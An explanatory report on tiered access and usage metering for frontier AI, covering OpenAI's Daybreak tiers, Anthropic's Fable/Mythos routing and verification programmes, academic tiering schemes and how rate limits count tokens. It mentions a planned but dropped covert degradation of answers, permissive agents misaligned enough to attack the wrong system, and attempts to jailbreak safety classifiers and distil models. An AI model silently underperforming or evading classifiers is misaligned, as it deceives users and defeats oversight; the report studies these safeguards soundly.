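# Tiered access and usage metering as tools for governing frontier AI

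## What are tiered access and usage metering?

Tiered access and usage metering are two ways of controlling an AI model after it has been built. Under tiered access, different groups of users get different capabilities, limits or conditions of use. Usage metering means recording how much each identified account uses a model, so that the provider can bill, report or limit that use. Software companies have long used both to make money. During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also used tiers for safety. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that the three companies offered the cybersecurity abilities of their frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) to vetted defenders first, and in some cases only to them.

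### One request, three users

Suppose a software maker has published details of a serious flaw in a widely used program, and three users ask an AI service to write code that exploits it. A security team needs such code to confirm that its fix works, but an intruder could use the same code to break in.

One of the three has no account. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, works without one in supported countries, though only for one conversation at a time, according to OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page*. The standard safeguards apply to the request. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives sample answers to almost exactly this request. By default, the user gets either a notice that the chat looks like a cybersecurity risk or a refusal with an offer of safer help, such as a tool that checks whether a system runs an affected version.

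Another user works for a company that pays for better models and a larger allowance. In August 2026, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026), free accounts could use only the smallest model in OpenAI's newest family, and the larger ones required a subscription or payment by use. The company may well get a better version checker than the anonymous user, but it does not get the demonstration, because a paying customer without special approval has the same standard safeguards as everyone else. OpenAI states that a purchase alone does not guarantee such approval.

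The vetted security team gets a working demonstration with instructions and steps for repair. OpenAI's sample also includes a request to run the demonstration against a live system. The model refuses this request even from the vetted team, and offers advice on checking systems the team owns. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group, goes ahead. It writes the tool for the live target and tests it on a local copy.

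These are the company's own illustrations of how it intends its system to work, and the tiers have changed since May. By the end of November 2026, the entry tier for vetted defenders, Daybreak Blue, kept the standard safeguards on OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Customers needed the stricter tier, Daybreak Red, for looser safeguards. Approved customers already had different levels of access in August, when SiliconANGLE reported the results of an OpenAI test made up of advanced security requests. The public model completed 1.5% of them, Daybreak Blue 2%, and the restricted model behind Daybreak Red 95%. Blue's low score is not a malfunction, because the tier isn't meant to support such work, but a team vetted for Blue that tried it would have noticed little difference from the public model.

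The allowances also differ. Providers count text in tokens, the small units that models read and write. They set rate limits, which cap the requests or tokens an account may use in a given time. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists three standard tiers for business customers of a different provider. The lowest lets a customer spend up to $500 a month and generate up to 400,000 output tokens a minute with Claude Opus 5.5. The highest allows up to $200,000 a month and 2 million output tokens a minute.

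### The powers a host keeps

Tiered access and usage metering depend on where the model runs. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware. Running a trained model to produce an output is called inference. With hosted access, customers send requests through a website or a programming interface (API), the provider runs inference on its servers, and the weights stay there.

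Every request therefore passes through machines that the host controls. The host can look up which account sent the request and what that account may do. It can estimate the size of the input before the model starts and count the output as the model produces it, which is how Anthropic applies its token limits. Screening software can block the request or the answer, and the host can keep a record afterwards.

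That position gives a host four powers. It can monitor use and investigate apparent abuse, limit how much anyone consumes, and update the model or its safeguards for every customer at once. It can also revoke access by closing an account, withdrawing a capability or retiring a whole model. OpenAI, for instance, plans to remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, and customers who rely on it must replace it by then.

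A developer could not enforce such a date on a customer who had a copy of the weights. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list much the same powers and conclude that a developer loses each of them over any copy that someone downloads. The copy runs on somebody else's machine, so the developer has no account to look up and no request to intercept. The developer of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify, lacks these powers from the start.

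Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, describes a model as both information, a file that people can inspect and copy, and a tool that does useful work. A host can let people use the tool in certain ways while keeping the file. Releasing only part of the information is a poor substitute. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft published without the last piece of code needed to generate text, because its makers worried about offensive output. Users could not generate text unless they found a replacement for the missing code online, and then they could use the model without restriction. No partial release would have allowed only the good uses. A developer also cannot take information back, and those who receive it can pass it on. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, records that Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion in hosted form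 in 2022, planning to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the launch.

As an intermediate arrangement, a developer can ship a model that works only with a licence key, or encrypt the weights so that they are useless without one. Shevlane considers these methods less secure than hosting and calls the approach an uphill struggle. He thinks it is worth attempting mainly where a system may lack an internet connection, as in a self-driving car.

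Holding the weights makes control possible but doesn't guarantee it. Solaiman notes that customers can share passwords or screens. They can also copy a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Shevlane suggested query quotas partly to guard against this. Monitoring also depends on what the host has promised about privacy. Some business customers have agreements that the provider will not retain their data, and OpenAI requires a separate safety-processing arrangement before these customers can use GPT-6 Cyber, its newest restricted model.

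### Five choices in every access rule

Shevlane described controls on use as answers to the questions who, what, when, where, why and how. An access rule in the 2026 programmes can be broken into five choices.

| Choice | What the provider decides | Example from autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Which people or organisations qualify, and how to check them | OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to Daybreak Red organisations that obtain a further approval |
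| Which capability | Which models they can use, and which requests those models refuse | Anthropic's public models block most cyber work; its verification programme loosens the blocks |
| How much | Requests, tokens or money per period | Anthropic sets a rate limit for its Mythos models separate from the one for its Fable models |
| Where | Which networks, projects, products or countries | API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must by default come from approved networks |
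| When | Start and end dates, and whether the capability is on by default | GPT-6 Cyber went to selected customers on 5 November, with the rest of Daybreak Red to follow over some weeks |

The Anthropic programme in the second row has three tiers of its own, which Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced in October.

Deciding who gets access usually involves a know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which the provider verifies a customer's identity before or while providing a service, as banks have done for decades. Providers can also control when access applies, down to a single request. For example, even an approved Daybreak customer gets the standard refusals unless someone switches the programme on for the request, so that the company's ordinary work does not run with loosened safeguards by accident.

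Shevlane's list omits "why". Purpose arguably matters most here, since the defender and the intruder send the same words, but it is also the hardest thing for a host to observe. Providers mostly address it through the other choices on the list. OpenAI asks applicants to describe their defensive work, which makes purpose part of "who". It then limits them to internal projects and bars them from building the capability into products for their own customers, which makes purpose part of "where". This approach is imperfect, because an approved team on an approved network can still target a system it has no right to test, and the host then has to fall back on monitoring.

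A provider can also use one of these choices to make up for another. If it knows little about a customer, for example, it can set a stricter limit on how much the customer uses. Anthropic does this with new business customers, who may start below the standard limits as a precaution against fraud and abuse. Their limits rise automatically as they build up a history.

### Tiers and meters are separate things

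Tiered access determines which users can use which capabilities, and usage metering measures how much they use them. The two usually appear together, but either can exist alone. Companies blur the distinction by using the word "tier" for both.

Anthropic's spending tiers meter usage but barely differentiate access to capabilities. Customers move up based on usage history and account standing, and higher tiers give them more service. Opus 5.5 is available in all three standard tiers, and moving from $500 to $200,000 a month does not unlock requests that the model previously refused. Customers who want that access have to apply to the verification programme, which considers what kind of security work they do.

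A gated download is the reverse case, with tiered access but no metering. The developer vets applicants and sends the weights to those who pass, but has no count of what they do afterward. Solaiman calls gating an unreliable technical mechanism for downloadable models because researchers share things within their circles, though the gate still creates a barrier.

Some tiers involve no vetting. Free and paid ChatGPT accounts are tiers because they offer different models, but a customer only has to pay to get the paid one. This matters for judging safety claims, because a provider learns little about a customer's intentions from a card payment.

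### How the idea developed

The argument grew out of a narrower concern about what AI researchers should publish. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while it studied possible misuse. Shevlane does not count this as structured access, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, harmful or not, and anyone who downloaded one could alter it.

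OpenAI released GPT-3 through an API in 2020. It approved users and sorted uses into those it considered generally safe, such as extracting keywords, those it banned, such as spam, and those it judged case by case, such as writing social media posts. In a 2022 chapter, Shevlane generalized this approach as structured access, a controlled, arm's-length interaction between user and system that prevents harmful use and stops users from getting round the restrictions by modifying or copying the system. Shevlane already mentions tiers for different types of user and quotas on queries, and gives a precedent from outside AI, laboratories that print DNA to order and screen each order for dangerous sequences.

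A year later Solaiman set out a gradient with six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through a cloud service or API, downloadable, and fully open. Each step towards openness makes outside research and auditing easier and control harder. Solaiman treats gated versus public access as a separate choice, which applies to both downloads and hosted models. The gradient did a lot to replace the crude division of models into open and closed.

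Solaiman's gradient is a single line from closed to open, which suggests that risks and benefits change in step along it. *Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) points out that there is little evidence for this, and proposes three separate elements. Model aspects are what a developer might share, such as weights, code, training data or outputs. Access styles are what people may do with them, such as sample outputs, inspect, fine-tune (train the model further on new data) or modify. Access groups are who gets access, from company staff and government institutes to outside researchers and the public. One model can then sit at several points on Solaiman's gradient at the same time. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) calls the combination of these elements an access regime. For example, a company might share weights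 with a government safety institute, offer trusted researchers fine-tuning through an API, and give the public a chat window. OpenAI's and Anthropic's cyber programmes fit this description better than they fit any one level of the gradient.

### What access rules are not

An access rule applies to a model that already exists, while a development licence would apply earlier, to anyone who wants to train a powerful model. Toh and Jain separate the question of how capable a system may become from the question of who may obtain a given capability. They argue that most existing regulation addresses developers and leaves the second question nearly untouched. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and it places duties on the developer. A government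 could regulate either development or access alone, for example by licensing developers but leaving them free to sell to anyone.

Controls on chip sales restrict who can buy the processors that train and run large models, whoever made the models. They matter most for people who hold model weights themselves, since ordinary consumer machines are unlikely to run the largest models, as Solaiman points out. A customer who uses a hosted model doesn't need these processors because the host supplies the computing power, so only an access rule on the host's side can stop that customer from renting the model.

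## How are users and capabilities sorted into tiers?

A provider has to judge how dangerous a capability is and how far it can trust the person asking for it. Researchers have proposed two general methods. The Access Assessment Matrix of 2024 pairs kinds of access with groups of users, and the Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model of 2026 grades the AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic have built working programmes that follow neither method closely but run into many of the same difficulties.

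### The Access Assessment Matrix

Kembery and Reed proposed the matrix because AI companies were deciding case by case who could use a model and how, and published little of their reasoning. The companies' safety frameworks, which set out their commitments on handling dangerous capabilities, did not fully specify who should get access or how. OpenAI's framework at the time mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but did not define a trusted party. Kembery and Reed wanted each company to publish a Responsible Access Policy that used the matrix to show its access decisions.

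The matrix pairs styles of access, from a chat window to a download of the weights, with user groups, and a company has to gather evidence on both. It tests what the model can do under each style of access, since a model that refuses a request in a chat window may comply once it is fine-tuned. It also profiles each group's resources, time, goals and skill at getting results out of a model. If the evidence for a combination is unclear, the company can give the group temporary access through an API and closely monitor how they use the model.

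In the policy, the company also commits not to open any style of access without a clear case that doing so is safe, and to keep its decisions under review. The policy states which test results would lead the company to extend or withdraw access, how it will weigh the effects on users, and who is accountable. This lets customers who build on a particular kind of access know what to expect.

Kembery and Reed leave the thresholds to the companies. They admit that evidence on the risks of different access arrangements is generally lacking, and that modelling malicious users will be hard. They also point out that the company filling in the matrix has a conflict of interest, because looser access can bring it more paying customers even where it helps some malicious ones.

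### The Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model

Toh and Jain propose that an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, rather than the companies, should sort AI systems into three tiers. A system's tier determines who may have it and on what terms. A "system" can be a model or an agent built on one.

| Tier | Purpose | Capability | Who may use it | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI for Learning | Education and AI literacy | Deliberately limited | Anyone, even anonymously | Open |
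| 2. AI for Exploration | Research, development, experiments | Substantial, but below the frontier | Registered users, with checks that tighten as capability rises | Open or gated |
| 3. Full-Scale Frontier AI | Work with the highest stakes | At or near the frontier | Vetted organisations, with full logging | Not publicly downloadable |

The body looks at four axes. It estimates capability from the computation used in training, benchmark scores, and tests of dangerous abilities such as helping with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Toh and Jain want the dangerous-ability tests to count most at the boundary between Tiers 2 and 3.

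Autonomy has five levels. At level 0 the system only answers prompts, and at level 1 it uses tools within a single turn, with a person confirming. At level 2 it carries out multi-step plans with human checkpoints. A level 3 system works for extended periods with authority to act on the outside world, and a level 4 system can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it is deployed. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards Tier 3 even if its capability scores would put it in Tier 2.

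The domain-consequence axis raises the tier of systems that specialise or operate in fields where mistakes can do serious harm, such as biological design, aviation, defence and critical infrastructure. The usage and safety axis starts from the purpose the developer declares. A system for general education is a candidate for Tier 1, one for research or development is at least Tier 2, and one for autonomous operation is at least Tier 3. The body then reviews the safety evidence, including whether the system's safeguards survive attempts to remove them by fine-tuning. It can place a system one tier higher until the developer supplies that evidence.

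Each axis points to a tier, and the highest one decides:

T = max{T_C(C), T_A(A), T_D(D), T_S(S)}

Here C is capability, A autonomy, D domain consequence and S the usage and safety indicator, and each T on the right is the tier, from 1 to 3, that one axis indicates. A low result on one axis cannot offset a high result on another, so a developer cannot bring a frontier model down to Tier 1 by calling it a teaching aid.

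Toh and Jain also define the breadth of access, X, on a scale from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone may download the system anonymously), and require that X ≤ B(C, A, D, S). The limit B must not rise as capability (C), autonomy (A) or domain consequence (D) increases, and must not fall as demonstrated safety (S) improves. It reaches zero at a maximum capability beyond which nobody should build or deploy a system. They give no formula for B, so a regulator would have to set the numbers.

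### A coding agent under the four axes

Suppose a start-up builds a coding agent from a mid-sized model and wants to publish the weights. The agent works overnight and may change code on the live servers of the start-up's customers, which are ordinary online shops.

| Axis | What the assessor finds | Tier indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Useful, but well below the frontier; little help to an attacker in tests | 2 |
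| Autonomy | Long periods of work with authority over outside systems (level 3) | 3 |
| Domain consequence | Ordinary retail websites | 1 |
| Usage and safety | Declared as a development tool; safety tests passed | 2 |

The highest value is 3, so the start-up must not publish the weights and may serve only vetted organisations. If it had declared that the agent was meant to operate autonomously, the last axis would also have indicated Tier 3.

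The start-up now adds a checkpoint at which a person approves each change to a live server. Autonomy drops to level 2, which no longer pushes the system towards Tier 3, and the highest value becomes 2. The start-up may now be able to publish the weights, perhaps behind a registration form. But the model has not changed, and anyone who downloads it can remove the checkpoint. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes the general difficulty that an agent's capability lies in the software around the model as much as in the model. Toh and Jain keep Tier 3 weights private because safety tests do not carry over to altered copies, but this doesn't help when somebody else turns a Tier 2 model into a Tier 3 system.

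Anthropic currently sells its frontier model Claude Fable 5 to anyone and advertises how long it can work on its own. Under Toh and Jain's scheme, its capabilities alone would place it in Tier 3, and only vetted organisations could use it.

### Can anyone measure the axes?

Capability is the best studied of the four but is still hard to measure. Training computation is easy to count beforehand, but Toh and Jain concede that its relationship to capability changes as training methods improve. Ansari adds that a developer can get better results from a model without further training, for example by having it attempt a problem many times. Benchmarks become less useful because their questions leak into training data and models eventually answer nearly all of them correctly.

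Tests of dangerous abilities come closer to what matters, but they leave a lot to judgement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability but can't establish that a model has it. OpenAI also treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what users may eventually get the model to do. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model it introduced in June 2026, fell short of the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models.

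Autonomy is easier to observe, because an assessor can check which permissions an operator has granted. As the coding agent shows, though, the result applies to only one installation. Domain consequence has no scale, only a list of high-stakes fields, and a general-purpose model may serve both a hospital and a homework club. Declared usage is whatever the developer writes down, so an auditor needs to see how people use the system to check it. The fine-tuning test of safeguards is the most concrete part of the fourth axis, since an assessor can run it as an experiment.

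With four noisy measurements, the maximum rule will tend to place systems in too high a tier. One reading that is too high is enough to raise the tier, while one that is too low often has no effect because another axis sets the tier. This bias is arguably right for a safety rule, but it would shut out some harmless users, and more of them as the noise increased.

### How OpenAI sorts models and users

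OpenAI sorts users and capabilities in separate documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sorts models by the severe harm they could contribute to, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It has three risk tiers for cyberattacks. A Tier 1 model offers help comparable to public resources or assists with known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model removes bottlenecks for small groups, for example by automating a whole attack against a reasonably well-defended target. A Tier 3 model, equipped with tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks from a high-level goal.

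The framework has similar tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and, more tentatively, for loss of human control. It has none yet for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI thinks monitoring may address better than tests before release. OpenAI uses these tiers to help decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. The tiers do not sort users, and the framework has no criteria for deciding which users to trust, so Kembery and Reed's 2024 complaint still applies.

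The rules for users developed in a separate programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI launched in February 2026. Individuals who verified their identity met fewer refusals on security work, and a limited set of organisations got more permissive models. In April OpenAI added further tiers. Users in the highest tier received GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled software without its source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme would grow to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that only about 40 organisations were getting Anthropic's equivalent.

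In May, OpenAI brought this work into Daybreak, a wider cybersecurity initiative. According to CyberScoop, Daybreak had three levels: ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with trusted access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. The current names, Blue and Red, date from August.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains how Blue and Red differ. A screening system outside the model can block a request, or the model can refuse it because of its training. At its August launch, Blue removed the external screening, but the model still refused the most sensitive requests, which is why Blue scored low on OpenAI's test of advanced requests. For Red, OpenAI trained a separate model to refuse less often. The first version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed only 57.3% of the requests in that test, and approved researchers complained of persistent refusals. Its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, reached 95%.

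A more permissive model isn't necessarily more capable. OpenAI did not expect the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to outperform the ordinary GPT-5.5 in every area, because it had mainly trained the model to refuse fewer requests. It did train GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at finding and exploiting flaws, but that model was worse than the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol at writing up the flaws it found, apparently because its reports were sometimes too short.

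The same tier can also come with different safeguards on different models. A Blue customer gets reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol but standard safeguards on GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI seems to be more cautious with more capable models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed its Astra model after it showed critical hacking abilities in testing. OpenAI has since released Astra, and in late November it was working on extending the model's reduced refusals from Red customers to Blue ones.

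### From application to revocation

Everyone starts with the standard safeguards, which allow a good deal of security work. OpenAI lists secure code review, patching and threat modelling (working out how someone might attack a system) as uses that need no special approval.

Individuals who want more access from OpenAI must be at least 18, hold an eligible paid plan, and secure their account before verifying their identity. They set up at least two secure ways of signing in, including a physical security key, and OpenAI turns off their password and the usual recovery by email. In April, the identity check required a photo of a government identity document, which a company called Persona processed (Willison, 2026). The physical key makes it harder for a thief to take over an approved account and the tier that comes with it, but it isn't evidence of the applicant's intentions.

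OpenAI may next ask about the purpose, in which case applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security experience, the defensive work they want to do and the workspace they will use. OpenAI weighs the answers along with the identity check, the risks and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community. That last factor is slightly at odds with the company's stated preference for clear, objective criteria. A large security firm can presumably demonstrate this ability more easily than a student who finds bugs at weekends. Completing every step does not guarantee approval.

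Approved individuals get Blue. With a few exceptions, Red is open only to approved businesses and other organisations, where an administrator chooses which employees or projects may use the extra capability. OpenAI requires customers to work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and to agree to a policy against cyber abuse.

Providers keep a record of approved work in most cases. Daybreak approval does not include a zero-retention agreement, and in April OpenAI warned that permissive models might come with limits for customers who have one. It was especially concerned about customers who reach its models through another company's platform, where it may not see who the user is or what the request is for. Anthropic goes further and keeps all traffic on Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and any later model of similar or greater ability for 30 days, including traffic through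 other companies' platforms. It promises to log every time an employee looks at the data, to delete it afterwards in almost all cases, and not to train on it.

Both companies say more about how customers gain access than about how they lose it. OpenAI monitors approved users, and it gave existing individual members until 1 October 2026 to meet the hardware-key requirement or lose access. But its overview of Daybreak lists no grounds for removal and describes no appeal procedure, giving only a support address for cases where a safeguard blocks legitimate work. Kembery and Reed's advance commitments on withdrawing access would fill part of this gap.

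### Fable and Mythos: one model in two tiers

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected security teams and makers of critical software under Project Glasswing, because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting flaws to release widely. About 150 organisations had received it by June, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). Anthropic chose the partners and added more from time to time, in consultation with the US government.

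In June, Anthropic offered the general public a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but has different safeguards. Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted.

When a user sends a request to Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check it for signs of misuse, looking for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. If they flag the request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5, and Anthropic tells the user about the switch. The company argues that a reply from Opus is far better for the user than a refusal.

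Anthropic's evidence suggests that the routing worked when nobody tried to get round it. In a test mode that blocked flagged requests, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive cyber tasks. With the fallback on, it performed about as well as Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 scored far higher. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the classifiers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the safeguards across the board), but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic suspended both models later in June because of US export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that they returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique that prompted the export-control order in over 99% of cases.

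At launch, the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The current share may differ because Anthropic then added the July classifier and later relaxed some of the others. The average also covers all users, so it is a poor guide to how often the safeguards affect the people most likely to need the blocked capability. A security engineer or a biochemist could meet the fallback every day, while someone who writes marketing copy may never see it.

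The safeguards also affect harmless work. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously and expected them to catch harmless requests. When it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, again with identical weights, Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, which tests how well a model works through a computer's command line. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, notes that Anthropic attributed the gap to the cyber safeguards, although the tasks had no cyber content. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. Routing a request to a weaker model can therefore also mean routing it to one that is easier to manipulate.

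Routing also makes it harder for outsiders to tell what they are testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some evaluators held back confidential questions because of the 30-day retention rule. Anthropic had originally planned to make Fable 5 less effective, without telling the user, for one narrow category of requests, those that would help develop a frontier AI model. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company dropped this plan within 48 hours after a strong public reaction. The user now always sees the switch, which matters for fairness as well as testing because customers can hardly challenge a restriction they don't know about.

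The newest versions keep the two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) again describes a single underlying model. Organisations no longer have to wait for an invitation to Glasswing and can apply for Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program or a parallel Life Sciences Verification Program.

### Biology

Biology needed its own programme because Anthropic had blocked so many biology requests. Earlier Claude models refused only a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons. Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough for Fable 5, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 instead.

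Anthropic found it hard to draw a line between useful and dangerous capabilities, and one of its tests shows why. Adeno-associated viruses are small viruses that researchers use to carry gene therapies into cells. Anthropic asked its models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. The Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. This skill is useful for designing therapies, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

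According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic cut Fable 5's broad biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, but kept them for dual-use fields such as virology and toxicology. For researchers in those fields, Anthropic had planned a trusted-access programme that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber safeguards.

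Anthropic unlocks each field separately, so a vaccine researcher does not get help breaking into computers, which the work does not require. Toh and Jain's single tier number cannot make this distinction on its own, because a system that reaches Tier 3 through biology alone counts as Tier 3 for every purpose. Kembery and Reed's matrix comes closer if a company defines its user groups and styles of access narrowly enough.

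### What an identity check leaves open

Even a narrow programme has to decide about individual requests, and the wording often doesn't reveal the purpose. One of OpenAI's examples from August asks for a Mac program that gets past the system's password prompts and decrypts the cookies saved in Chrome. People testing a company's defences might need such a program, but so might account thieves. The public model, Blue and GPT-5.5-Cyber refused the request, while GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. Both cyber models belonged to the Red tier, so the outcome within that tier depended on the model. OpenAI relied on Red's admission rules to keep thieves away from GPT-5.6-Cyber.

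This relies heavily on vetting, and an identity check proves only who somebody is. A security professional with a real passport and a real employer can still attack a competitor. Verification mainly gives the provider someone to hold responsible. That deters people with a career to lose more than it deters a criminal beyond the reach of the courts, or a government's hackers working behind a respectable company. The volume of traffic adds to the problem. Ansari points out that customer checks suit large training jobs, where a few identifiable customers book computers for a long time, much better than a stream of small requests that software often generates.

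OpenAI combines identity with other evidence about a user, including what it calls "trust signals." It also restricts approved accounts to stated uses, requires legal attestations and watches for misuse. When it described its trusted-access tier in May, OpenAI said some requests would stay blocked even for vetted users, including those for stealing credentials, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems. The company doesn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves," and would rather automate admission over time than choose users by hand. Automated checks would treat applicants more consistently, but they would have to rely on signals that a patient attacker can also acquire.

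Anthropic relies more on the classifiers and the fallback model, so that a harmless user flagged by mistake gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none. It thinks ruling out universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. The 30-day records help with detection because some attacks are spread over many requests that each look innocent.

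Neither approach has satisfied the defenders it is meant to help. In August, Axios reported that many of them faced high refusal rates across frontier models. Loosening the rules for vetted users helps, but it adds a risk that vetting cannot remove. OpenAI acknowledges that a model with reduced safeguards can do damage through misalignment (acting against its user's intentions) as well as through misuse. An honest customer's permissive agent may still attack the wrong system. OpenAI therefore advises approved teams to run such agents in isolated environments, specify which systems the agents may access, and have an automatic reviewer check risky actions before the agents take them.

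## What does metering measure, and what can a usage limit stop?

A provider vets a customer once or occasionally, but it meters every request. Providers built their meters for billing and for allocating scarce capacity, and the meters still mainly count what providers charge for. This constrains how usage limits can serve safety, because a limit can only act on what the provider counts.

### One request through the meter

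Suppose an insurance company has written a program that answers its clerks' questions about a policy manual. When a clerk types a question, the program sends it to Claude Opus 5.5 along with the manual. The manual is 200,000 tokens long and the question is 50 tokens. Anthropic uses the same sizes in one of its examples.

The request carries an API key, a string of characters that identifies the customer's software. Anthropic uses the key to look up the organisation that pays and the workspace, a subdivision the customer set up for one project or team. The lookup doesn't identify the clerk. Limits apply to the whole organisation, so the question draws on the same allowance as the company's other programs, unless the company has set lower limits for individual workspaces. The request also specifies a model, and each model or group of models has its own allowance.

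Anthropic's servers then estimate the size of the input and compare it with what remains of the allowance. Clerks ask about the manual all day, so the program has asked Anthropic to cache it, which means storing the model's processed version of the text so that the model doesn't have to process it again. The standard limit doesn't count tokens that the model reads from the cache, so the request uses 50 tokens of the allowance instead of 200,050.

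The model may reason at length before it answers. The customer pays for all of this reasoning but usually sees a summary at most. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation, which says reasoning tokens are invisible through the API but "billed as output tokens", and gives an example of a request that used 2,624 of them. If the model uses 1,200 tokens for reasoning and 300 for the answer, the clerk's question has produced 1,500 output tokens. The program can set a maximum, but this doesn't always cap the total. Anthropic's *Crear un mensaje* explains that a request that uses tools on Anthropic's servers can call the model more than once, and the maximum applies to each call separately.

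The answer comes back with a usage record. RubyDoc.info's *Anthropic::Models::Usage*, which documents the record, lists new input, cached input, output, the number of server tool requests, the service tier and the region where inference ran. The counts also go into the organisation's usage history, usually within five minutes. If the allowance had run out, the program would have received an error instead, often with the number of seconds to wait.

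Even for this one request there is no single correct count of input tokens:

| What the count is for | Input tokens |
|---|---|
| Everything the model has in front of it | 200,050 |
| The standard rate limit | 50 |
| Reserved capacity, under rules from August 2025 | 20,050 |

The last row refers to Priority Tier, a service for customers who commit to capacity in advance. For this service, Anthropic counted a token read from the cache as a tenth of a token, and a token written to the cache as 1.25 or 2 tokens, depending on how long the cache kept it. Each count suits its purpose, but anyone who writes a rule about "tokens" has to specify which tokens, since the largest count here is about 4,000 times the smallest.

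### How a rate limit works

Anthropic enforces its rate limits with a method called the token bucket. The name is older than language models, and "token" here means a permit to send one unit of traffic. The bucket holds at most B permits and refills at a steady rate r. Each unit of use removes a permit, and when the bucket is empty the customer has to wait.

A customer who starts with a full bucket has B permits and gains at most rT more over a period of length T. Nobody can spend permits that were never in the bucket, so total use over that period is at most

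B + rT

The burst size B matters over short periods and hardly at all over long ones. If the limit is 2 million input tokens a minute and the bucket holds one minute's worth (Anthropic doesn't publish the burst size), a customer could use up to 4 million tokens in the first minute, twice the nominal limit. Over a day, the customer could use up to 2.882 billion tokens, and the burst would be less than 0.1% of that. A provider that wants to prevent sudden spikes therefore needs a small bucket or a second rule. Anthropic warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, and it has separate "acceleration limits" that can block a customer whose traffic rises sharply.

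Usage limits can vary widely between customers. Ansari recorded Anthropic's limits in May 2026, when the lowest standard tier started at 30,000 input tokens a minute for some models and the highest went up to 10 million. Ignoring the burst, a customer could use 43.2 million input tokens a day at the lower limit and 14.4 billion at the higher one, about 333 times as many.

The bottom of that range has since risen a long way. No standard tier was at 30,000 by late November 2026:

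| Model | Lowest standard tier, input tokens a minute | Same, per day | Highest standard tier, input tokens a minute | Same, per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 500,000 | 720 million | 4 million | 5.76 billion |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 million | 2.88 billion | 10 million | 14.4 billion |

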